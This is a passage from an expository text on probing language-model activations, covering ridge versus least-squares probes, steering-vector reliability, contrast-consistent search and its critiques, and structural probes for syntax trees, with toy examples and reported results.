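Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼzⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼzⱼfⱼ. Dividing through by n, the number of examples, then gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

Least squares is the case λ = 0. It gives each component a weight equal to the component's covariance with the target divided by the component's variance, so a component with very little variance can get a very large weight.

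| Component | Covariance with target | Variance | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight, λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| Low variance | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01 |

The high-variance component explains 25 percent of the target's variance and the low-variance component explains 1 percent. Yet least squares gives the low-variance component 40 times the weight, so the fitted direction is almost 89 degrees from the high-variance component. The ridge penalty reduces this angle to about 2 degrees, but the probe then explains just under 25 percent of the target's variance instead of 26 percent.

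The low-variance component may have no real relationship with the target. In a random sample of n examples, a component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σᵥσf/√n, where σᵥ and σf are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Here σᵥ is 0.01 and σf is 1, so the chance covariance is about 0.001 with 100 examples. With 10,000 examples it falls to about 0.0001, but the component's least-squares weight is still about 1, four times that of the high-variance component.

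As the ridge penalty λ grows, the weights become proportional to the activations' covariances with the target, so a component unrelated to the target gets no weight, even if its variance is high. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations, so rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before fitting, as researchers often do, changes which directions the penalty suppresses.

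A network can also use a low-variance direction if its later layers amplify it. Emneby and colleagues therefore claim only that least squares is prone to picking up unused directions, not that ridge regression must find the used ones. Least squares can also go wrong when the unused direction does not have low variance, as with the second coordinate of the toy network, which has a variance of 4.

### Testing the directions in two transformers

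Emneby and colleagues compared least squares and ridge regression with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on the outcomes of interventions. The first network was a small transformer that earlier researchers had trained to predict symbols from a simple random process. The process moves between three hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and these three probabilities were the target for the probes. The researchers could calculate them exactly, along with the correct prediction for any values they might take, so they knew what output each intervention should produce.

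The second network was Llama-2-7B, and the target was a person's year of birth. Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted the probes to the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they replaced one person's component along it with another's. They then measured the squared error between the decade the model predicted and the second person's true decade of birth.

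| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the direction from distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Distributed alignment search | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
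| Llama-2-7B | Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

(In the small transformer, each method finds a plane rather than a single direction, and the angle is the larger of the two that describe how the planes are tilted against each other.)

Least squares predicted the target best in both networks, but intervening along its direction changed the output least. On Llama, the intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. The activations vary so little along this direction that swapping one person's value for another's hardly changes the state. The standard deviation along it was about 0.14, compared with about 2 along the ridge direction.

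Emneby and colleagues also checked whether the components with the largest least-squares weights affect the output together. They ran distributed alignment search on Llama using only the 100 most heavily weighted components, and found no direction that changed the output. Those components held only 35 percent of the squared weight, so the check doesn't rule out an effect from the rest.

Sampling noise can't explain the result in the small transformer, because the dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues don't say where the small covariances in that network came from.

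The researchers used the intervention test to choose the ridge penalty. They fitted about a dozen probes with different values of λ and reported the one with the lowest intervention loss. This selection can't account for the whole result, since they fitted every candidate only to predict the target and one still came within 30 degrees of the direction trained on interventions. But regularisation can't replace an intervention test if choosing the penalty requires one.

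The results in the table also come from the data used for fitting. In a separate check of probe loss, Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data. On Llama, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 on the fitting data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge loss barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. Checking held-out predictions would have revealed a problem there. But in the small transformer, least squares predicted held-out data about ten times better than ridge regression, even though the least-squares direction had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues report no held-out test of the intervention losses.

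On Llama, the ridge direction removed only about half the squared intervention error, which reduced the typical error from 3.7 decades to 2.7. Distributed alignment search reduced it to 2.5. Some of the remaining error may arise because the target was each person's true birth decade rather than the model's own answer, which could be wrong for some people in the dataset.

As the penalty increased on Llama, the ridge direction first turned towards the one from distributed alignment search and then away from it. A very large penalty gives the covariance direction, the equivalent of the difference in means for a continuous target. An intermediate direction therefore did better here than the covariance direction. Emneby and colleagues tested only one large language model. Their analysis also covers continuous targets, whereas most probes predict categories with logistic regression.

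### When the difference in means steers unreliably

The difference in means is an average, so it can describe individual pairs badly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied when this makes steering unreliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour. In one dataset, the behaviour was preferring an immediate reward, and the model chose between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

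For each dataset, Braun took 250 questions, appended each of the two answers in turn and recorded the activations at the answer token in layer 13. The steering vector was the mean difference between the activations for the two answers. Braun added it to the model's state on 500 new questions and measured how much it raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer.

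Steering increased the target behaviour on average, but reduced it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

Two measurements on the fitting data predicted which datasets would steer well. The first was how closely the pair differences agreed, which Braun measured by averaging their cosine similarities to the steering vector. In the toy network, both differences are (2, 4), so the agreement is 1. Adding a third coordinate containing c × u, which cancels in the mean, would lower the agreement to 0.91.

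Braun's second measurement, d′, was how well the classes separated along the steering vector, calculated as the distance between the class means divided by the typical spread within a class. In the toy network, the class means are 2√5 apart along (1, 2)/√5 and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5/√5, so d′ is 20. In Braun's datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ both went with larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

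Even in datasets that steered poorly, the classes barely overlapped along the direction found by logistic regression, though they did overlap along the difference in means. This is expected because Braun measured separation on the fitting data, which had 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions, whatever their labels. Perfect separation by a fitted probe is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour will steer well.

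Braun suggests that steering fails when no single direction represents the behaviour well. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it, because pairs can disagree for other reasons. For example, the two answers in each pair differ in letter as well as behaviour. If the answer showing the behaviour is A in some pairs and B in others, the letter's effect can cancel in the mean but still make the individual differences disagree.

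Closer agreement among the pair differences doesn't seem to improve steering by itself. Braun compared seven formats for writing the pairs, some of which added instructions or worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Adding instructions made the pair differences agree much more closely, and in some formats ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set. But no format gave clearly better steering than the others, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the rest.

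## Finding a direction without labels

Computing a difference in means requires knowing which member of each pair has the property. Some questions have no reliable labels, because people share a misconception or can't check the answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), looks for a truth direction without labels. It is based on the rule that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. A probe that detects truth should satisfy this rule on every pair, even if nobody knows which member is true.

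### Contrast-consistent search step by step

The method answers each yes-or-no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts and produces two activations, x⁺ after "Yes" and x⁻ after "No".

These differ in truth and in their last word. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues normalise each side separately, subtracting the mean of all the x⁺ from each x⁺ and the mean of all the x⁻ from each x⁻.

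A linear probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, p = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid function. Call the two numbers p⁺ and p⁻. Training chooses w and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
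| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The method needs both losses because a probe that gives 0.5 to everything minimizes the consistency loss, and one that gives 0 to everything minimizes the confidence loss. The method answers "Yes" to a question if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. In the first row the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The losses don't determine which of the two groups of statements is the true one. Reversing the signs of w and b turns every p into 1 − p. If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to one, this only swaps them, so the loss stays the same but every answer flips. Burns and colleagues resolved this by reporting whichever of the two labellings was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels. They also describe a method that needs no labels. If statements A and B fall into opposite groups, then "A and B" must be false, so the group it falls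 into is the false one. This works only if the model also evaluates the truth of the combined statement.

### The losses on the toy network

In the toy network, let c now represent whether the answer to a question is true, and let u represent a feature of the question itself. Each pair then contains one state with c = +1 and one with c = −1.

| Right answer | u | State after "Yes" | State after "No" |
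|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | (1.5, 2) | (−0.5, −2) |
| No | +1 | (−0.5, −2) | (1.5, 2) |
| Yes | −1 | (0.5, 2) | (−1.5, −2) |
| No | −1 | (−1.5, −2) | (0.5, 2) |

Both sides already have a mean of (0, 0), so normalisation changes nothing. It would matter if there were a third coordinate equal to 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No". A probe with a large weight on that coordinate would have almost no loss and would answer "Yes" to every question. Subtracting each side's mean sets that coordinate to zero everywhere.

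With w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the average loss over the four pairs is about 0.126. With w = (0, 1) it is about 0.014. Both probes classify all four questions correctly, but the one that reads the coordinate the network doesn't use has the lower loss. If the weights can grow without limit, the loss tends to zero for both, so it doesn't distinguish a used coordinate from an unused one.

### How well it worked

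Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up half the time, scored 67.2 percent, and logistic regression with labels scored 83.7 percent.

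Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with absurd questions and answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate false answers while still representing the correct ones.

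Another test placed the answer word in the middle of the prompt and read DeBERTa's activation at the end, where the model's output should contain little information about the answer. CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 71.6 percent for a method that used the model's outputs at that position. The probe was therefore detecting more than the model's output there.

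These results are all accuracies. Burns and colleagues changed the prompts and the training data, but didn't change an activation to see whether the output would change. They were looking for knowledge that a model might not express, so a direction with no effect on the answer wouldn't necessarily count as a failure.

### Why the losses don't single out knowledge

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve as low a loss as one tracking the right answer. For example, a probe's output could depend only on whether the question has an even number of words, with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if it does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. This probe would have the lowest possible loss. Its consistency loss would be zero because the two numbers always add up to one, and its confidence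 loss would be zero because the smaller number is always zero.

A second proof starts from any existing probe, even an imperfect one. Suppose it gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 on some question. Replacing each number by one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss is still 0.01. The original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it rewards numbers near 0 and not numbers near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ before squaring, which gives 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, reversing the answers on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe can give any classification and still have the same loss as the original.

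The proofs show that such probes exist as functions, but a linear probe may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. For a linear probe to follow a property of the question, the activation has to contain something that depends on that property and also flips between "Yes" and "No". Experiments are needed to determine whether real activations contain this.

### Probes that found something else

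Farquhar and colleagues wrote prompts asking whether film reviews from the IMDb dataset were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B from 50 random starts. The probes predicted sentiment well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50 percent when the words were added, and many of them predicted the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods, clustering the pair differences and taking their first principal component, also predicted the word.

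This test favours the distraction because the researchers read the activation at the last token, which now belonged to the added word. In the next experiment, the answer came last again. The prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

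The probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a feature representing whether the two sentiment words ("positive" or "negative") match would give the same result. Such a feature flips between the two members of each pair, as the losses require.

In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, but it never stated her opinion of the text. Nearly half the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The two simpler methods remained accurate. This result may depend on the model, because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, couldn't reproduce it on three other models.

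Even ordinary changes in the prompt's wording affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. The effect was less systematic in the other two models. Without labels, a researcher would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

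Burns had suggested elsewhere that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, which would let researchers list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, since representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Their experiments don't measure the number of such features. The experiments also changed only the prompts, not the activations, and measured only accuracy.

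### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before fitting the probe. A third toy coordinate illustrates the problem they describe. Let this coordinate be 3au, where a is +1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No". The feature u is the same in both members of a pair, so au changes sign between them. The mean of au is zero over the "Yes" members and over the "No" members because u is equally often +1 and −1, so ordinary normalisation does not remove it. A probe on this coordinate has a low loss and predicts u.

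Cluster normalisation has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. This cancels anything that flips, including truth, and keeps what the members share. In the toy network the averages are (0.5, 0, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0), depending on u.
2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar. The toy pairs form one group with u = +1 and another with u = −1.
3. Normalise the "Yes" side and the "No" side separately within each group.

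In the group with u = +1, the third coordinate is always 3 after "Yes" and −3 after "No", so subtracting the group means sets it to 0. The first two coordinates become (1, 2) when c is +1 and (−1, −2) when c is −1. The truth information remains because each group contains some questions whose right answer is "Yes" and some whose right answer is "No". If every question with u = +1 had the answer "Yes", step 3 would remove the truth information along with the distraction.

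On Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with added words, this time drawing pairs of random words from a dictionary.

| Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| First principal component of the differences | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. The researchers used the clusters only for training and normalised the test data in the ordinary way, so the improvement doesn't depend on assigning test questions to clusters.

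The repair works on distractions that split the questions into groups. Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't separate what a model knows from its representation of what a simulated character knows. The random-words experiment measures only how accurately the probe predicts sentiment and doesn't change the model's state.

### What the two losses do

In the original tests by Burns and colleagues, the first principal component of the pair differences scored 70.1 percent, about one point less than CCS, even though it uses no consistency loss. The contrast pairs may therefore account for most of CCS's success.

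Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that a CCS probe doesn't need to separate all true statements from all false ones, because its answer depends only on the difference between the two activations. CCS answers "Yes" when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Since the sigmoid always increases, this is equivalent to w·(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0.

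They also argue against reading p as a probability. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions, probes on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident values but were right only 52.3 percent of the time. Probes on its decoder gave values close to 0.5 and were right 97.8 percent of the time.

Schouten and Bloem retrained CCS on Llama-2-7B with one loss at a time. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over 30 random starts.

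| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

So the consistency loss, which expresses the logical rule, contributes little by itself. Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to stop the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent that instead by fixing the length of w and removing directions in which the data doesn't vary. Even then, accuracy with only the consistency loss stayed between 58 and 77 percent.

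This is because the consistency loss is small along any direction in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose w·x is 0.01 for one member of a pair and 0.02 for the other. Both values are positive, so the probe hasn't separated the pair. But the corresponding values of p, about 0.503 and 0.505, add up to almost one, so the consistency loss is only about 0.00006. If the activations were 100 times larger, the loss would be 0.37.

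The confidence loss pushes w towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. One of these directions often represents the property of interest, because the researcher built the pairs to differ in it. When none does, the loss leads the probe to a more prominent feature, as with "Banana" and "Shed".

### Sums, differences and an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem propose looking for a direction along which the sums x⁺ + x⁻ vary little relative to the activations themselves. The sum contains what the members of a pair share, and the difference x⁺ − x⁻ contains what separates them. Because the criterion is relative, a direction doesn't score well just by having high variance.

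For a direction w, let S be the total of (w·(x⁺ + x⁻))² over all pairs, D the total of (w·(x⁺ − x⁻))² over all pairs, and X the total of (w·x)² over all individual activations. One version of the criterion minimises S − X for w of length one, and another minimises the ratio S/X. Because (p + q)² + (p − q)² = 2p² + 2q², S + D = 2X, so making the sums small relative to the activations is the same as making the differences large relative to them.

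Both versions are eigenproblems, so a standard matrix calculation gives the best direction without training or a random start. The calculation also ranks further directions by their eigenvalues, which measure how well each direction meets the criterion. Fry and colleagues had already proposed a loss that balances S against D, with a parameter that sets their relative weight. When the weights are equal, this loss has the same solution as the version that minimises S − X.

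In the toy network, the ratio version gives the separating normal, (0, 1), because the sums don't vary at all along it. The subtraction version gives about (1, 2.10), close to the direction of change, (1, 2). Both directions give the correct answer to every toy question. But replacing the component of (1.5, 2) along (0, 1) with that of (−0.5, −2) leaves the output at 1.5, while doing the same along (1, 2.10) changes the output to about −0.42 and flips the answer.

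On Llama-2-7B, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy on most datasets, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one. Schouten and Bloem measured accuracy and examined the activations, but they didn't intervene on the network. They wanted separate methods for finding a direction that classifies and a direction that changes the property. They say they didn't achieve this, because within each version the sums and the differences lead to the same answer.

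The calculation does remove the dependence on random starts. Over 30 starts, CCS had a mean accuracy of 99 percent on the cities dataset, with almost no variation. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the mean was 54 percent and individual probes ranged from 46 to 61 percent. On SNLI, which also concerns inference between sentences, they ranged from 49 to 90 percent. The eigenproblems gave one answer each. On SNLI, the subtraction version was 82 percent accurate and the ratio version 73 percent. On RTE, both were 50 percent accurate, which is no better than guessing, even though each gave a unique answer.

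### When a dataset holds several contrasts

The eigenvalues can show why a dataset gives unreliable probes. If the pairs differ in only one property, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the others, as it was for the Amazon reviews. On the datasets where CCS varied most between starts, the eigenvalues were closer together.

One such dataset was COPA, where the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS had a mean accuracy of 59 percent on it. Two eigenvalues stood out. To interpret the direction for the first, Schouten and Bloem looked at the answers with the most extreme values along it and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. For example, when the premise was that a host served dinner, the answer that his guests went hungry scored high and the answer that they were gracious scored low. The direction for the second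 predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for the best CCS probe.

The toy network with the extra coordinate 3au behaves the same way. Its largest eigenvalue is 18, for the direction that reads au, and the next is about 9.9, for a direction that reads c. If the extra coordinate were au instead of 3au, its eigenvalue would be 2 and c would come first. The order depends on how strongly each contrast appears in the activations, so we can't tell from it which one is truth. Schouten and Bloem could identify the second COPA direction as truth because they had labels to check it against.

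Researchers can also vary several properties on purpose. Schouten and Bloem did this to replicate the finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) occupy a shared subspace. For each city they used four statements, such as these:

| Statement | Truth | Polarity | Truth without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
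| Lyon is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Lyon is in Peru | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Lyon is not in Peru | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Four statements form six pairs, and every pair differs in exactly two of the three properties. Schouten and Bloem put all six kinds of pair into one eigenproblem. On held-out cities, the first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the version without "not" was true, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones.

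Each of these three directions lines up with a recognisable property, which is evidence about the model. The first two properties are t and t·p from the earlier formula for negated statements, and affirmative statements alone can't separate them. The three directions are also perpendicular, but this isn't evidence about the model, because the subtraction version always produces perpendicular directions.

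### Checking a probe against reversed statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use negation to check a CCS probe after training it. They pair a harmful statement, such as a stereotype, with a safe statement that opposes it, and make two versions of each, one with "Yes" added and one with "No". The probe then gives four numbers, which we can write as s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one.

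Agreeing with the safe statement should count the same as rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. The first of their two measures, polar consistency, is

½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻).

It is negative when the probe favours the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other. The second measure, the contradiction index, is s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻, which is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements together. Three of the examples below come from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last is a probe that has learned nothing.

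| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours safe statements | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours harmful statements | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| No clear preference | 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two measures have to be read together, because the probe that always gives 0.5 has the best polar consistency and the probe with no clear preference has the lowest contradiction index. Even together, they hardly distinguish a preference for safe statements from a preference for harmful ones. CCS has the same sign ambiguity, and resolving it requires labels or a further assumption.

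In the extended version of the paper, Sadiekh and colleagues (2025) applied the measures to 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by an average of 0.274 and the contradiction index by an average of 0.322, while rephrasing the pairs changed them by 0.030 and 0.073. The word "not" appeared in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so detecting the word alone would not have separated them. The probes seem to have depended on how "not" changed the meaning. These averages cover only layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5 percent accuracy, and selecting those layers requires labels.

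Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the measures as evidence about a model's internal beliefs. However, a probe could produce the same pattern by detecting whether the answer word endorsed something offensive, rather than whether the model takes the statement to be true. They call replacing "not" a control intervention, but like the edits to the Spanish nouns, it changes the input text and doesn't test the direction CCS found.

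## Probing for trees and nested categories

The probes described so far predict one value for each state, such as true or false. A sentence's grammar is harder to capture this way because it consists of relations among all the words. Linguists often draw it as a dependency tree, in which every word except the root is linked to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it comes right before "was" in the sentence. A model that represented these distances could use them to work out that the chef, not the store, is out of food.

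### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for dependency trees in the distances between activations. Their probe is a matrix B. For two words with activations hᵢ and hⱼ at the same layer, it predicts that the number of links between them is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

the squared distance between the two activations after B has transformed them. Hewitt and Manning fitted B to sentences with human-annotated trees, minimising the absolute difference between the predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. They divided each sentence's total by the square of its length, because a sentence of n words has about n² pairs. One matrix has to work for every sentence.

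Taking the minimum spanning tree of the predicted distances gives a tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. This tree shows which words are linked but not which word in each link depends on the other. A second probe, with its own matrix B, predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, as ‖Bh‖². The deeper word in each link is the dependent one.

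They tested the probes on BERT and on ELMo, an earlier recurrent language model.

| Representation | Links recovered (%) | Correlation with true distances | Root identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
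| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

The untrained layer is the most useful baseline. It mixes information from neighbouring words but has learned nothing about language, and the probe on it mostly linked neighbouring words. BERT scores about 23 points higher.

Hewitt and Manning expected that a neural network used as a probe would recover more links. They chose a restrictive probe to test a specific claim about how the activations are arranged, not to build the best parser. They also limited how many dimensions B could keep. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, although the activations had 768 or 1,024.

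### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than ordinary distance, but they did not settle why. One likely reason is that ordinary distance can't fit most trees exactly.

Suppose a node O in a tree has three neighbours, A, B and C. Each neighbour is one link from O and two links from the other neighbours. If ordinary distance is to match the number of links, A and B must be 2 apart and both 1 from O, so O must be the midpoint between them. By the same reasoning, O is the midpoint between A and C. But then B and C are the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

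Squared distance avoids this if each link has its own perpendicular axis:

| Node | Position |
|---|---|
| O | (0, 0, 0) |
| A | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) |

The squared distance from O to each neighbour is 1. The squared distance between A and B is 1² + 1² = 2, and it is also 2 for the other two pairs.

The construction extends to any tree. The root is at zero, and every other node is at the sum of the axes for the links between it and the root. When we subtract one node's position from another's, the axes for shared links cancel, leaving one axis for each link on the path between the two nodes. The squared length of the difference is therefore the number of links on that path. A node's squared distance from zero is its depth, so the same arrangement suits the depth probe. PAIR, a research group at Google, calls this a Pythagorean embedding and notes that the number of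 dimensions limits the size of the tree. An exact fit needs one dimension per link, or 24 for a sentence of 25 words.

Squaring matters only for fitting the probe. Once B is fixed, taking the square root of every predicted distance doesn't change their order, so the spanning tree stays the same.

### Changing the tree that the probe finds

Like the earlier probes, a distance probe can perfectly fit something the network doesn't use. Suppose we treat the two values of c in the toy network as two nodes joined by one link. The squared distance should then be 1 between states with opposite values of c and 0 between states with the same value. The matrix B = (0, 0.25) achieves this exactly, because the second coordinates of states with opposite values of c differ by 4. A perfect distance probe must give zero weight to the first coordinate, the only one the network uses, because any weight on it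 would separate states that differ only in u.

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) edits BERT's activations to test whether the model uses the syntax tree. The test sentences have two valid parses, and the word that would decide between them is hidden. In one set of 243 sentences, BERT had to choose "was" or "were" to fill blanks like the one in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". "Were" means that the boy and the dog are both falling, while "was" makes "the dog" the start of a new clause.

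Tucker and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations at one layer by gradient descent until the probe's predictions fitted one of the two parses. They then ran the remaining layers on the edited activations. With distance probes, BERT's predictions shifted towards the word that fitted the chosen parse. The effect was clearest with a three-layer nonlinear distance probe. Editing the activations at BERT's layers 6 to 14 towards the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural verbs. A second set of 60 sentences, in which the hidden word could be a noun or an adverb, gave similar results.

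The probes had learned only from distances in annotated trees, without labels for singular and plural verbs, so it is harder to explain the result by saying that they were detecting grammatical number. But gradient descent can change anything that affects the probe's output, so the edits may also have changed features that merely correlate with tree distance.

The depth probe predicted depth well, but edits made with it had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues also tested a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. In one example, the model was given a sentence about smart women and "rich men who were desperate" and asked who was desperate. The description could apply to both groups or only to the men. The probes again did well on the model's activations, but its answers depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which parse they imposed. The fine-tuned model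 may not use the syntax that the probes find, though Tucker and colleagues accept that a null result can't prove this.

### H-probes on a tree-traversal task

Trees are implicit in ordinary text, but in *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models an explicit tree and asked them to find a path through it. Each was a full binary tree with one or two levels below the root, for a total of three or seven nodes. The nodes had random numbers as labels, and the prompt included a text drawing of the tree. In half of the 1,000 problems, the model had to give the shortest path between two nodes, and in the other half, it had to go from one node to a second and then to a third.

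The researchers tested three reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and three chat models. The largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solved 88.5 percent of the problems, while the best chat model solved 17.9 percent. They recorded the activations for each node label in the model's final answer, and then fitted the probes in three steps:

1. They reduced the activations at each layer to their first 10 principal components, which held about 90 percent of the variance in most layers.
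2. They fitted a distance probe, a projection from those 10 components to between two and five dimensions. Its target was the number of links between two nodes.
3. They fitted a depth probe to the same components by ridge regression.

Half of the problems served for fitting and half for testing. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the nodes of the true tree.

Both probes beat the shuffled baseline, with the best results in layers 25 to 35 of the largest reasoning model. The five-dimensional distance probe had a mean squared error of 0.402 at its best layer, so its typical error was about 0.63 links. A two-dimensional distance probe did almost as well, with a mean squared error of 0.408. The depth probe was weaker, with a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and true depth at its best layer.

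Dawes and colleagues used ordinary distance, whereas Hewitt and Manning used squared distance. Ordinary distance can fit a single path exactly, since all the nodes on a path can lie on a straight line, but not a seven-node tree, because each of the root's two children has three neighbours.

Using paths creates a possible confound. Two nodes on a shortest path that are three links apart in the tree are also three places apart in the answer. On half of the problems, a probe could therefore predict every distance in a correct answer from the positions of the labels alone. Problems with three chosen nodes can be exceptions because the path may turn back on itself. The shuffled baseline doesn't address the confound because shuffling the nodes also breaks the relationship between distance and position. A baseline that predicts distance from position alone would address it.

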